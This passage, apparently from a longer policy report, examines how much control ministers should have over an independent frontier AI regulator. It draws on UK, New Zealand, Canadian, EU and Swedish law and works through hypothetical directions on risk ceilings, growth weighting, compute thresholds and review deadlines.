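Governments promote AI, buy it and use it in war, and these roles can conflict with judging its safety. The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the committee's job is to unlock the technology's opportunities while managing it safely. In the United States, the testing centre is still part of the Commerce Department (Kornbluh 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). That department exists largely to promote American business.

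Every government has to balance growth against safety. Moving the regulator out of the ministry leaves that conflict in the cabinet, which may still control the regulator's budget, but it makes the conflict easier to see. If an independent regulator finds a model too dangerous and ministers want it released anyway, they have to overrule an existing decision. If the regulator were inside a ministry, officials might settle the matter before anyone wrote the finding down.

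The conflict is sharpest over military use, because the armed forces may want a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers an extreme case in which the US government itself develops AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system more permissions. Because the board would depend on the project for most of its information, she adds separate audit and risk-monitoring teams and a protected channel for staff to dissent. Her proposal suggests that the argument for independent judgement still applies when the developer is the state, and it may even be stronger, since no outside company could complain or go to court.

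### The democratic objection

How much risk to accept is a question of values, and experts have no special authority to answer it. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice, and cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. A Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), also doubted that people like Altman could safely balance AI's benefits against its harms. But nobody would have elected the head of an independent regulator either. If the regulator blocked the release of a model because it might help terrorists, even though it could also speed up medical research, voters who disagreed would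 have no direct way to remove the person responsible.

Voigt, in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, notes that critics accuse such bodies of promoting technocracy at democracy's expense, and that some political scientists even think they strengthen populists. Majone (1998) accepted that delegation raises new problems of legitimacy, but argued for solving them by making regulators more accountable rather than less independent. Another reply is that voters may sensibly choose to limit their own future choices. An essay published by Social Europe calls this "democratic delegation" and cites Italy, which gave up control of its monetary policy when it joined the euro.

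These replies support letting a regulator decide how to pursue a goal more strongly than they support letting it choose the goal. Voters who broadly agree on low inflation can let a central bank set interest rates, but they may not agree on how much danger to accept for more capable AI. On the other hand, elections give voters little control over individual decisions, because they choose a government on many issues at once and few would change their vote over one AI model.

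Some politicians think that elected leaders should be the safeguard. On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the USA had one "in spades". Scribner (2026) reports in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that this was the third time in three days he had pushed back against calls for AI safety regulation. Burnham has expressed a milder version of this view, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

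Trump's version depends on the qualities of one person, but a statute also has to work under presidents he would think less of. It also provides no second opinion if the President is wrong about the danger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that, on the same day, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Burnham's version is compatible with a regulator, because an elected government can shape policy by deciding what the regulator is for. One of the international guardrails he proposes would also let independent experts check how developers manage their risks.

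Ministers have a stronger claim to decide when national security is at stake. They receive intelligence that they cannot publish, and they answer for relations with other countries. Suspending a model can cut off allies' access or reveal that the government knows about a planned attack, and a regulator cannot negotiate with a foreign state about either. But almost any frontier model has some bearing on security, so a general security exception could cover every case. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of AI for security reasons and thinks that some of this is justified. He fears, however, that it will leave the technology under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Giving the regulator secret evidence to weigh would reduce the need for ministers to decide, but it would not be enough if the evidence was too sensitive to share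 or there were only hours in which to act.

Ministers may also give decisions away to avoid blame. Ball argues that weighing the interests of different groups is the job of legislatures, and that a central regulator makes it too easy for politicians to pass hard political choices to a supposedly technical body. For example, requiring a lawyer to check legal advice written by AI would affect lawyers' incomes and the cost of advice to everyone else, and safety tests cannot settle whether to require it. Legislators could reduce the problem by limiting the regulator to catastrophic risks and deciding such questions themselves. But an Act cannot stop ministers from writing a vague mandate and later criticising the regulator's interpretation of it.

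A regulator cut off from politics may also come under the industry's influence. The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* describes American bank regulators as a leading example. Finance changes quickly and few people understand it well, so bankers can bluff their supervisors about the harm a new rule would do, and AI developers could probably do the same. Wills thinks the danger is greatest where companies pay much more than the public sector.

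Companies can also influence ministers. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. A regulator's officials may defer to a company because they rely on its knowledge or hope to work there, while a minister may do so because the company promises investment or supports a campaign. Public records of meetings and limits on later employment would help in both cases, and neither measure requires giving ministers control of the regulator's decisions.

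### Dean Ball's case against a central regulator

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to a central government regulator whether or not it is independent. His 2025 paper starts from public choice economics, which studies regulators as people with their own incentives. He considers capture by AI developers a real risk, but worries more about groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. If a single regulator had broad powers, any of these groups could lobby it to slow the technology down or make it less useful.

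Ball also doubts that government could do the work well. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and overseeing AI will probably require using AI. Congress may not fund the work even when both parties support it; Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which lacked the money and computer systems to enforce controls on AI chips properly. Companies may also hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball calls a licensing regime "too deep a concentration of power" over so fundamental a technology.

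Ball proposes instead that government authorise several competing private bodies to check the developers. In his 2025 paper, joining was voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. In 2026 he added that private bodies could pay specialists more and might win other countries' trust more easily. He disclosed that he was about to take a job at OpenAI, one of the companies such bodies would check, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to reject it.

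Much of his argument concerns regulators with a broad remit. A regulator limited to a few catastrophic risks would give lawyers and media companies less to lobby for, and would hold less power, though it would still have trouble with money and staff. Using private bodies would not remove the question of ministerial control, because someone has to license them and be able to withdraw the licence. Ball suggests giving that role to a federal agency or a council of appointed officials. A minister who could tell that agency which auditors to approve would have indirect influence over every developer those auditors checked. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers and a popular model for AI, works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency.

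Ball also concedes that his private bodies would at first mainly check whether developers were following their own safety frameworks. In effect, each developer would decide how much risk the public should bear, which is what Austin objected to in Altman's remark.

### Separating risk tolerance from risk assessment

One compromise is for ministers to set the level of risk the country will accept and for the regulator to judge whether a particular model meets it. A UK select committee has adopted this division. Voters can remove the ministers who make the value judgement, and the regulator's staff understand the tests needed for the technical one. A minister who sets the limit before knowing which models will exceed it also has less opportunity to punish a particular company.

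The division works best when the regulator can estimate the risk fairly precisely, but even then ministers have to understand what they are accepting. Suppose they decide that no model may have more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack in its first year. If developers release 20 models that just meet this limit, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one contributes to such an attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, which is roughly 20 times the risk ministers may have thought they were accepting.

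This division becomes harder to maintain when the evidence is too uncertain to give a single number. Suppose the regulator's experts put the risk from a new model between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 3,000. The model would meet the ministers' limit on the best guess but exceed it on the most pessimistic estimate. Which estimate to use depends on how cautious the country wants to be, which the limit does not specify. In choosing one, the regulator would be making a political judgement while appearing only to apply the ministers' limit.

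Such uncertainty is normal for frontier AI. Hastings-Woodhouse reviewed developers' safety frameworks in September 2025 and found that many danger thresholds were poorly defined. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would place a model at its next safety level, and xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would trigger a response. She described the science of evaluating models as nascent. In June 2026 Ball thought that nobody quite knew how to write an excellent safety standard, and that developers would learn only from experience with models in use.

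Ministers could also take back some of the judgement by setting rules for how the regulator handles uncertainty. They could require it to use the pessimistic estimate for risks of mass death, or require developers to prove that a model is safe rather than the regulator to prove that it is dangerous. But ministers would have to set these rules before they knew which model the rules would affect, and with so few developers they will often know already.

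A further problem is that models have benefits as well as risks. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and people may reasonably accept more risk from a very useful model than from one that adds little. If the risk limit ignores benefits, the regulator may have to block a model that would have prevented more attacks than it enabled. If the regulator can weigh benefits against risks, it takes over part of the value judgement. If ministers weigh them for each model, they are deciding individual cases again.

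The assessment also depends on facts that ministers know or control. A model is more dangerous if hospitals and banks are slow to fix their software, or if a hostile government is preparing to use it. The regulator would need this information from ministers, who could then influence the assessment by choosing what to tell it. If ministers submitted the information in writing, in secret where necessary, a court or parliamentary committee could at least check later what they had said.

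However carefully ministers write the limit, the regulator will still have to make some value judgements. It can make these visible by stating in each decision what its tests showed, what remained uncertain and how cautious it chose to be. Ministers who think it was too cautious, or not cautious enough, can then change the general rule for later models without reopening that decision.

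## General policy direction: what ministers may tell the regulator

A minister who wants a regulator to be stricter, quicker or more considerate of business can ask Parliament to amend the Act, or can issue a formal direction, publish a statement of policy or write a letter. The table lists the main instruments in rough order of legal force, strongest first.

| Instrument | Effect on the regulator | Example |
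|---|---|---|
| Objectives in the Act | It must pursue them, and only Parliament can change them | A duty to prevent catastrophic harm from AI |
| Ministerial approval of codes | Its rules take effect only if the minister lets them through | Codes of practice under the UK's Online Safety Act |
| Binding policy direction | It must carry out the policy | Directions to Canada's telecoms regulator |
| Strategy statement | It must consider the statement and publish a response | The UK government's strategic priorities for online safety |
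| Duty to have regard to a policy | It must consider the policy but may decide against it | Economic policy statements to New Zealand's competition regulator |
| Letter of expectations | It has no legal duty to comply | Ministers' annual letters to public bodies in New Zealand |

A regulator's statutory objectives come first because a minister cannot normally use a lesser power to contradict the Act that sets them. If Parliament gave a regulator the single objective of preventing catastrophic harm from AI, a direction to help domestic developers win market share would probably be unlawful. But objectives are usually broad, and a regulator with several has to decide how to balance them. Ministers use the other instruments mostly to influence that balance.

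A minister who approves a regulator's codes has a say over its rules. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes codes of practice that tell online services how to meet their safety duties. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, as Parliament passed it, Ofcom sends each draft to the Secretary of State, who normally puts it before Parliament. The Secretary of State can instead direct Ofcom to modify the draft, but only for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. The Secretary of State must give reasons for the direction, unless doing so would harm security, public safety or foreign relations, and cannot require Ofcom to recommend a particular measure. The original bill allowed directions for any reason of public policy, but the government narrowed it after critics said this threatened Ofcom's independence. The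 same grounds would be much wider in a frontier AI statute, because a code for frontier models might list the tests a developer must run for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and nearly every line would concern national security or public safety.

The Online Safety Act also lets the Secretary of State issue a statement of strategic priorities, after consulting Ofcom and laying a draft before Parliament, where either House can reject it. Ofcom must have regard to the statement and publicly explain within 40 days what it will do in response, so anyone can later compare what ministers asked for with what the regulator did. Ministers normally cannot amend a statement for five years, but can do so sooner after a general election or a significant change in government policy. The second exception is broad because ministers can usually change policy themselves.

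A document's name does not reliably show how binding it is. The UK Treasury uses its remit letter to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee to set the inflation target that the committee must pursue, while in its remit letter to the Financial Conduct Authority it only recommends aspects of economic policy for the authority to consider.

### "Have regard to" and "give effect to"

Statutes usually define a regulator's duty with one of these two phrases, and courts treat them very differently.

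New Zealand's High Court considered the weaker phrase, "have regard to", in *New Zealand Co-operative Dairy Co Ltd v Commerce Commission* (1992), a case about a merger of dairy co-operatives. Both the Commerce Commission, the country's competition regulator, and the court had to have regard to a ministerial statement of policy. The court held that a decision-maker must give such a statement genuine attention and thought, and then as much weight as it considers appropriate. The decision-maker may conclude that other considerations outweigh the statement.

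In *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), the House of Lords held that a hospital could depart from a statutory code for psychiatric hospitals only for cogent reasons. A UK regulator that rejected a minister's policy with only a sentence of explanation would therefore be taking a legal risk, even if its Act said only that it must have regard to the policy.

The leading New Zealand case on the stronger phrase, "give effect to", is about salmon farming. Local plans had to give effect to a national coastal policy, which told authorities to avoid adverse effects on outstanding natural landscapes. A board of inquiry weighed this policy against others and rezoned four protected areas for salmon farms. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014) held that "give effect to" means "implement" and creates a firm obligation, and it found the rezoning of one outstanding area unlawful. The court noted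 that until 2003 the statute had required only that plans "not be inconsistent with" the coastal policy, and that the new wording had strengthened the duty. Drafters who want a duty of intermediate strength could still use the old wording.

The court cautioned that a duty to give effect to a specific, unqualified policy may in practice be more prescriptive than a duty to give effect to an abstract one. If ministers told an AI regulator to "keep risks to the public acceptably low", it would have to implement that policy but could decide almost everything about how to do so. If they told it to refuse any model that scored above 20% on a named test of hacking ability, it would only have to run the test and apply the threshold.

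The salmon case concerned planning authorities, so it is an imperfect guide to how a court would treat a regulator. Later judges have also disagreed about how absolute policies to avoid harm are. In *Royal Forest and Bird Protection Society v New Zealand Transport Agency*, the Supreme Court found the facts different enough from the salmon case to justify another result. Justice Glazebrook dissented, arguing that such policies left no exception, even a narrow one, for significant infrastructure.

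### New Zealand's Crown Entities Act

New Zealand's *Crown Entities Act 2004* (Parliamentary Counsel Office text as at 6 June 2026) sets the general rules on how far ministers can direct arm's-length bodies. It divides bodies created by statute into three types. A minister may direct a Crown agent to give effect to a government policy that relates to its functions and objectives (section 103), but may direct an autonomous Crown entity only to have regard to such a policy (section 104). A minister may not give an independent Crown entity either kind of direction (section 105). Another Act can provide otherwise for autonomous and independent Crown entities. A separate section bars ministers from using any of these powers to demand a particular result for a particular person.

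Under the Act, WorkSafe, the Civil Aviation Authority and Maritime New Zealand, which regulate safety at work, in the air and at sea, are all Crown agents, the type closest to ministers. The Commerce Commission, the Financial Markets Authority and the Electricity Authority are independent Crown entities. The middle category consists mostly of cultural and financial bodies, such as the national museum and the managers of the state pension fund. New Zealand seems to have thought it more important to keep ministers away from decisions about markets than from decisions about safety. One exception is the body that investigates transport accidents, which is independent, perhaps because it may have to criticise the government. A frontier AI regulator would share features of both the safety and the market regulators, because its subject would resemble aviation safety but its decisions would affect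 competition between a few rich companies.

Under section 115, the minister must consult the body before giving a direction, but need not consult anyone else or give reasons. As soon as practicable after giving the direction, the minister must publish it in the *Gazette*, the official journal, and present a copy to the House of Representatives. A direction can therefore bind a regulator before the companies it regulates have seen it. The body has to comply only if the direction is in writing and signed by a minister with the power to give it.

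Under section 115A, a direction may specify an expiry date. If it doesn't, the minister must review it after five years, but it stays in force even if the review is late. The minister has to consult others only as far as he or she thinks necessary, and must report the outcome only to the body and those consulted. Five years is a long time in frontier AI. A direction issued in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, would only now be due for its first review.

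A stricter procedure applies when the ministers for finance and the public service jointly direct public bodies to support a "whole of government" approach, for example by sharing computer systems to save money. These directions can bind even independent Crown entities, but the ministers must address them to a whole category or type of body, or to a group of at least three that share a significant characteristic. The House then has 15 sitting days to block a direction before it comes into force.

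#### Statements and letters to independent regulators

The Commerce Commission is an independent Crown entity, but section 26 of the *Commerce Act 1986* requires it to have regard to the government's economic policies that the minister sends it in writing. The minister must publish each statement and lay it before Parliament. Under the section, a statement is not a "direction" for the purposes of the Crown Entities Act, so the minister need not consult the Commission first or review the statement after five years. A statement from September 2017 was still on the Commission's website in 2026.

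Letters are more common than formal directions. New Zealand's Public Service Commission tells ministers that formal directions are likely to be infrequent because ministers prefer voluntary compliance. The Cabinet Manual, published by the Prime Minister's department (DPMC), gives a similar explanation and mentions letters of expectations as an alternative. The Commerce Commission's *Government Expectations* lists letters about retail payments in October 2025, fuel in March 2026 and telecoms in May 2026, and a general letter each year. The telecoms letter told the Commerce Commission to begin implementing four recommendations from a government review. That is quite specific for a document with no binding force, and the Public Service Commission says ministers should avoid anything that could imply a direction to an independent entity. The Commerce Commission at least publishes the letters,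 so companies and MPs can see what ministers have asked for.

Ministers can also use a policy statement to commit themselves. The *Statement of Government Policy to the Electricity Authority* (2026), from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), combines broad aims, such as reliable power at the lowest possible cost, with specific tasks, such as ensuring that the system operator publishes an annual statement of gaps in supply. It also says that neither the government nor the regulator will rescue companies that fail to manage their own supply risks, because expecting a rescue would make them careless. This is Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain problem again. A published statement is a modest remedy, since ministers can still change their minds. A minister responsible for AI could similarly declare that the money a developer has already spent on a model will never count as a reason to release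 it.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Telecommunications Act allows the federal cabinet to issue binding directions to the telecoms regulator, the CRTC, but only "directions of general application on broad policy matters". Before a direction takes effect, the cabinet must consult the CRTC, publish the proposed direction and lay it before Parliament for 40 sitting days. The cabinet can specify that a direction applies to cases already before the CRTC, except those in which the time for final submissions ended less than a year earlier. In 2006 the cabinet told the CRTC to rely on market forces as far as feasible. A direction in 2019 put more emphasis on competition, affordability and consumers' interests, and one in 2023 replaced both. Elected governments thus changed the regulator's general approach without deciding individual disputes.

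EU law bars competition and energy regulators from taking instructions from government, but leaves governments some room to set general policy. Article 4 of the ECN+ Directive (2019/1) forbids officials of national competition authorities from taking government instructions when they apply EU competition law. Governments may still issue general policy rules that do not relate to sector inquiries or specific enforcement proceedings. Article 57 of the Electricity Directive (2019/944) contains a similar ban for energy regulators, but allows only general policy guidelines that do not relate to the powers and duties the directive lists for the regulator.

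The two clauses set different limits. A government could tell its competition authority to pay more attention to digital markets, because this would not concern a particular case. It could not tell its energy regulator how to set the charges for using the power grid, even in a guideline that treated every grid company alike, because setting or approving those charges, or the method behind them, is one of the regulator's listed duties. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced this second limit strictly.

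Ministers could set a general limit on risk if a frontier AI statute copied the competition clause, but not if it copied the electricity clause and listed "setting risk limits" among the regulator's duties. In the second case, Parliament would have given the regulator the value judgement about acceptable risk, perhaps without intending to.

### When a general rule affects one company

Most of these laws depend on a distinction between general policy and particular cases. General rules protect companies because a minister who makes a rule for thousands of businesses cannot know how it will affect each of them, and because many of them will complain if the rule is foolish. Neither protection works well when only a handful of companies build frontier models and officials know roughly what each will release next.

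Concentrated industries already have the problem that a general policy can affect mainly one company, though such a policy can still be justified. A September 2017 statement to the Commerce Commission, listed on MBIE's *Government policy statements*, concerned the resilience of electricity services in the Wellington region. One company, Wellington Electricity, runs most of the region's local network, and the following year the Commission allowed it to charge customers more to pay for earthquake preparations. Wellington lies on major faults, so the policy would have made sense whoever owned the network.

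An earlier statement is harder to judge. Scoop's *Govt. Delivers Policy Statement To Commerce Comm* reported that in 1999 the government sent the Commission a statement on the dairy industry, after extensive discussions with the industry's leaders about their restructuring plans, which included a merger that needed the Commission's approval. The minister presented the statement as an explanation of new policy, and the government said it wanted rules that would help the industry grow and make dairy farming more profitable. The Commission only had to have regard to the statement, so it could still reject the merger, and its draft decision went against it. The government had to persuade Parliament to pass a special Act in 2001 to allow the merger, which created the company Fonterra.

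Canada's cabinet issued a formally general directive to its nuclear regulator in 2007, during a dispute over a single reactor.

A common legal test is whether the class a rule affects is open or closed. A rule for "the three models now under review" covers a closed class because no other model can join it, while a rule for all models above a certain size covers an open class, even if only one model is large enough today. This test would catch crude evasions, but there are so few developers that an open class can have only one member for months, and that period may be the commercially important one.

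Another approach would be to require a minimum number of affected developers, much as New Zealand requires at least three bodies in a group. But this could prevent sensible rules. If only one company's model had a dangerous ability, ministers could not make a general rule about that ability until the models of at least two competitors had it too.

### Four directions to a frontier AI regulator

Suppose an Act requires a regulator to give effect to policy directions, under a procedure like New Zealand's, and the regulator is reviewing models from three developers. In the table, risk means the regulator's preliminary estimate of the chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack in its first year. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

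| Developer | Training compute | Estimated risk | Testing still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 in 1,500 | 900 staff-days |
| B | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 700 | 600 staff-days |
| C | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 4,000 | 200 staff-days |

#### A numerical risk ceiling

Setting a limit on risk is the clearest example of a decision ministers should be able to make. But a minister who has seen the table can use the limit to choose which models to block. A limit of 1 in 500 would let all three through, 1 in 1,000 would block only B, and 1 in 2,000 would block A and B. Each is a plausible round number, and nobody could tell from the direction why the minister had picked it.

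The obvious remedy is to apply a new ceiling only to later applications. It would also help if ministers did not see estimates for models still under review. Under the Crown Entities Act, public bodies must normally give their minister any information requested about their operations, but they can refuse if supplying it would limit their ability to carry out a legally independent function "in relation to a particular matter". An AI regulator could use a similar rule to withhold its estimates until it had decided on the application.

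If a ceiling applies only to later models, models already on the market may exceed it. The regulator would need its own power to re-examine them, and it should have to justify each re-examination with evidence about that model.

#### More weight for economic growth

An order to give more weight to growth would help some developers more than others, though it seems less open to favouritism because it names no company and applies to every model. Suppose the regulator compares a model's expected benefits with its expected harm, and refuses one with benefits of £2 billion and harm of £3 billion. If ministers told it to count benefits double, it would have to approve that model and any other whose expected harm was between one and two times its expected benefits. Decisions on clearly safe or clearly dangerous models would not change.

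If the order gave no number, the regulator could comply by adding a trivial amount of weight, and a court would struggle to find this too little. The order might then mainly signal that ministers wanted more approvals. If the Act had a clause like New Zealand's section 103, which requires the policy to relate to the body's functions and objectives, a regulator whose only objective was preventing catastrophe could also reasonably argue that the order was unlawful.

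Ministers can give more precise direction on economic growth by naming the decisions it should influence. The New Zealand Gazette's *Government Policy Statement* to the Commerce Commission on infrastructure linked regulated businesses' incentives to invest with the national goal of raising income per person to the top half of the OECD. An AI minister could likewise tell the regulator to let developers choose the cheaper of two safeguards that reduce risk equally. This would help developers without requiring the regulator to accept more danger. A duty to put growth above safety in some cases is a bigger change that only Parliament should make, through the Act.

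#### A 60-day wait above a compute threshold

Ministers might require every developer to wait 60 days before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Only A's model exceeds that threshold, but the class is open and other developers might soon join it. If the training compute of each developer's largest model grew fourfold a year, B would reach the threshold in about two months and C, which needs to double, in six months (4^0.5 = 2). The rule might therefore look ordinary in a year or so.

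For now, though, A would wait while its rivals sold their models. If a developer makes most of its money from a model in the first four months after release, a 60-day wait is half that period. A ban on naming companies would not help A, since the direction names nobody. A court could ask whether the minister's real purpose was to delay A, but purpose is hard to prove, and there might be a good reason for the rule, since the largest model is often the most likely to have abilities that nobody has tested before.

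The fairest solution is to exempt A's current application from the direction but let the regulator delay A's model under its ordinary powers if the tests reveal a danger. A would then face a delay only because of evidence about its own model. Developers might rush in applications whenever they expected a new direction, so the exemption should cover only complete applications that the regulator received before the minister published the draft direction.

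#### Clearing reviews within a month

Ministers have a legitimate interest in whether a regulator is slow. But an order to finish all pending reviews within a month, though it sounds like ordinary administration, would apply to a fixed set of reviews and affect them very unequally.

The three reviews need another 1,700 staff-days of testing. If the regulator has 50 testers who each work 20 days a month, it can do 1,000 in a month. It could finish C and B, which need 800 together, but the remaining 200 would be less than a quarter of what A needs. The effect then depends on how the Act treats an unfinished review. If it counts as an approval, the minister has in effect ordered the release of a largely untested model. If it counts as a refusal, the minister has blocked A. If the Act doesn't cover unfinished reviews, the regulator will be under pressure to test less thoroughly and may not admit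 that it has done so.

A time limit for future reviews would be much better. Ministers could direct the regulator to decide within, say, 90 days of a complete application, with extensions for stated reasons, and would have to provide enough money for the testers. The limit would cover companies that had not yet applied, so ministers would find it harder to set it to suit one of them.

### Drafting the power

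The most useful rule in all four examples is that a direction should not affect open cases. An application should count as open from the day the regulator receives it in full until the time for appeals has passed. The rule should apply to looser policies as well as stricter ones, because suddenly relaxing a policy can favour one company over its rivals. If ministers think a pending model is too dangerous to assess under the old policy, they should have to send the regulator their evidence or use whatever emergency power the Act gives them, and not disguise a decision about one model as general policy.

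Ministers should also have to publish a direction before it takes effect. Canada's 40 sitting days can take several months, which is probably too slow for AI, but 30 calendar days would give developers, MPs and outside researchers time to notice if a threshold applied to only one model. Some directions are more urgent. In 2020 the New Zealand Gazette carried a policy statement to the Commerce Commission on maintaining confidence in supplies of essential goods, such as groceries, during the pandemic, and a month's delay would have made it much less useful. An Act could let a direction take effect at once in an emergency but make it lapse after 30 days unless Parliament approved it.

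Publication is hardest when the policy itself is secret, like the classified benchmark behind the US threshold for covered frontier models. The government may have good reasons to hide the test questions, since developers could train models to pass and attackers could learn from them. But it can usually publish the kind of ability it is testing, the procedure for setting the threshold and the date of any change. If it cannot publish the threshold, a parliamentary committee or a judge with security clearance could examine whether officials chose it to catch a particular company.

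A duty to give reasons would be more useful if the Act specified what the reasons must cover, because ministers can easily write general statements about safety and innovation that reveal little. The minister should have to list the released and pending models that they know the direction would affect, and disclose any meetings with developers about it. If the direction would affect only one company, the minister should have to explain why the policy would still be right if a different company were in that position. The regulator could publish its own response, as Ofcom must for strategic priorities, and say how the direction would have changed its recent decisions. This would help identify directions that are probably unnecessary because they would have changed nothing, and suspicious ones that would have reversed a single controversial decision.

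Directions should expire after a year or two unless ministers renew them with fresh reasons. This would give ministers a regular occasion to raise or lower thresholds as the technology changed, without appearing to respond to one company's new model. Renewing directions too often would make the rules unstable, though, and developers need to know the policy before they begin a training run that may take many months.

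Finally, the Act has to cover letters and conversations, because ministers will be tempted to express their "expectations" privately if the formal procedure is demanding. New Zealand's rule that a body need comply only with signed, written directions is a good start, because it gives officials a polite way to refuse informal requests. The Act could also require the regulator to publish every ministerial communication about how it should use its powers within a week of receiving it, allowing delay only for material whose release would endanger security.

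## Individual instruction: bans, exceptions and overrides

A legislature can forbid ministers to intervene in a regulator's individual cases, or allow intervention only on certain grounds, such as national security. It can also let ministers openly replace a decision the regulator has already made. The choice matters most in an emergency, when ministers may know something the regulator doesn't, or may want a different decision.

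### Full bans

Sweden's constitution contains an unusually broad ban. Under chapter 12, article 2, no public authority "may determine how an administrative authority shall decide in a particular case" that involves using public power over an individual or applying the law (*The Instrument of Government*, English translation, scandinavianlaw.se, 2024). The ban binds the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, as well as ministers. The constitution protects courts in similar terms.

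Wenander's *Administrative Constitutional Review in Sweden* explains that Sweden organises its state authorities as separate bodies detached from the ministries. The ban therefore covers almost the whole administration. A Swedish AI regulator would have this protection from its first day, even if its Act never mentioned independence.

The article has no exception for national security, and the constitution's chapter on war doesn't add one. In wartime, if a statute authorises it, the Government may make rules by ordinance that would normally need an Act. It can therefore respond to a dangerous technology by changing the rules, but the authority still applies them to each case.

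Enforcement of Sweden's constitutional ban is largely political. The Riksdag's Committee on the Constitution examines how ministers do their jobs, can demand government documents, and reports at least once a year, so it usually finds interference only afterwards. Authorities must keep the head of the foreign ministry informed of matters that affect relations with other states. Ministers will therefore often know about a sensitive case, and could easily hint at the outcome they want when discussing it. Gilardi and Maggetti found that Sweden's financial regulator was less independent in practice than on paper, which suggests that even a constitutional ban has limits.

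The Swedish Government can also help a particular company without instructing anyone, by exempting it from an ordinance. It cannot grant exemptions from Acts. If Sweden put its safety requirements for AI models in an ordinance, ministers could exempt one developer, and the regulator could not enforce those requirements against it.

New Zealand's ban, in section 113 of the Crown Entities Act, is easier to change than Sweden's. Ministers may not use the Act to direct a body to do or not do "a particular act", or to bring about a particular result, "in respect of a particular person or persons". The plural would probably cover an order about three named developers. The section also bars directions on any "statutorily independent function", which the Act defines as one that a body's own Act requires it to carry out independently, or on which that Act forbids ministerial directions. But section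 113 limits only the powers in the Crown Entities Act, so Parliament could give ministers power over individual cases in a later AI Act, passed by an ordinary vote, whereas Sweden would have to amend its constitution.

### Exceptions in safety regulation

The ban on ministerial directions to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, is narrower and has no security exception. Under section 12 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the Secretary of State may give the HSE directions about its functions, or in the interests of "the safety of the State", but neither power allows directions about "the enforcement of the relevant statutory provisions" in any particular case. Even during a security crisis, a minister could not use section 12 to order the HSE to prosecute a particular factory or leave it alone.

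The ban's weakness is that it covers only "enforcement". Deciding whether a developer may release a new model is not obviously enforcement, since nobody has yet broken a rule. An AI statute that copied this clause might protect the regulator's decisions about fines while leaving its release decisions open to instruction.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety and security at British nuclear sites, has a broader ban with an exception. Section 92 of the Energy Act 2013, in *Part 3 Nuclear Regulation*, lets ministers direct the ONR generally but not "in relation to the exercise of a regulatory function in a particular case". The *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* justify this on the grounds that the ONR is an independent regulator whose expertise the minister should not be able to overrule in individual circumstances.

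The exception applies if the Secretary of State is satisfied that "exceptional circumstances relating to national security" justify a direction about a particular case. The direction must also be for nuclear security purposes, which broadly means protecting nuclear sites, material and information from people who might steal, attack or misuse them. After a terrorist threat, for example, a minister could tell the ONR to require more guards at a power station, but could not use the exception to overrule a finding that the station's cooling system was unsafe. The explanatory notes justify the exception on the grounds that the government has expertise in security. Section 92 does not restrict ministers to tightening requirements, so a direction could also relax one if the purpose was nuclear security.

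Ministers seem to use section 92 rarely, if at all. ONR's *Other agreements* lists two government documents that give the ONR duties or functions: a 2014 agreement and a 2024 letter about sensitive nuclear information. Neither was made under section 92, though the list might omit a secret direction.

Safety and security are harder to separate in AI. A jailbreak that makes a model write working cyberattacks is both a product fault and a security threat. An exception for "AI security purposes" would therefore cover much of what the regulator does. A narrower ground would be specific intelligence that the regulator lacks about an identified threat.

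The exception can also be much wider than the ONR's. Under section 9 of the *Energy Act 2016*, ministers may direct the UK's oil and gas regulator if they consider it necessary for national security or otherwise in the public interest. Directions on public-interest grounds can concern a particular case only in exceptional circumstances, but this restriction does not apply to directions on national security grounds.

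#### Orders to the company instead of the regulator

Ministers can also bypass the regulator and give orders directly to the company. Under *The Nuclear Security (Secretary of State Security Directions) Regulations 2018*, a minister who is satisfied that there is a relevant security threat may direct those responsible for a nuclear site. *Part XII Miscellaneous and Supplemental* of Northern Ireland's water law lets the minister order a water company, after consulting it, to do or not do a particular thing for national security. The company must comply despite any other duty it has.

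If a minister suspends a model in the minister's own name, everyone can see who made the decision. The regulator's finding that the model was safe still stands, and a court or committee can compare it with the minister's decision. The danger is that ministers with this power may bypass the regulator, much as the Commerce Department dealt directly with Anthropic in June 2026. Limits on instructing the regulator therefore achieve little unless they also apply to instructing the company.

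### The Treasury's powers over the Bank of England

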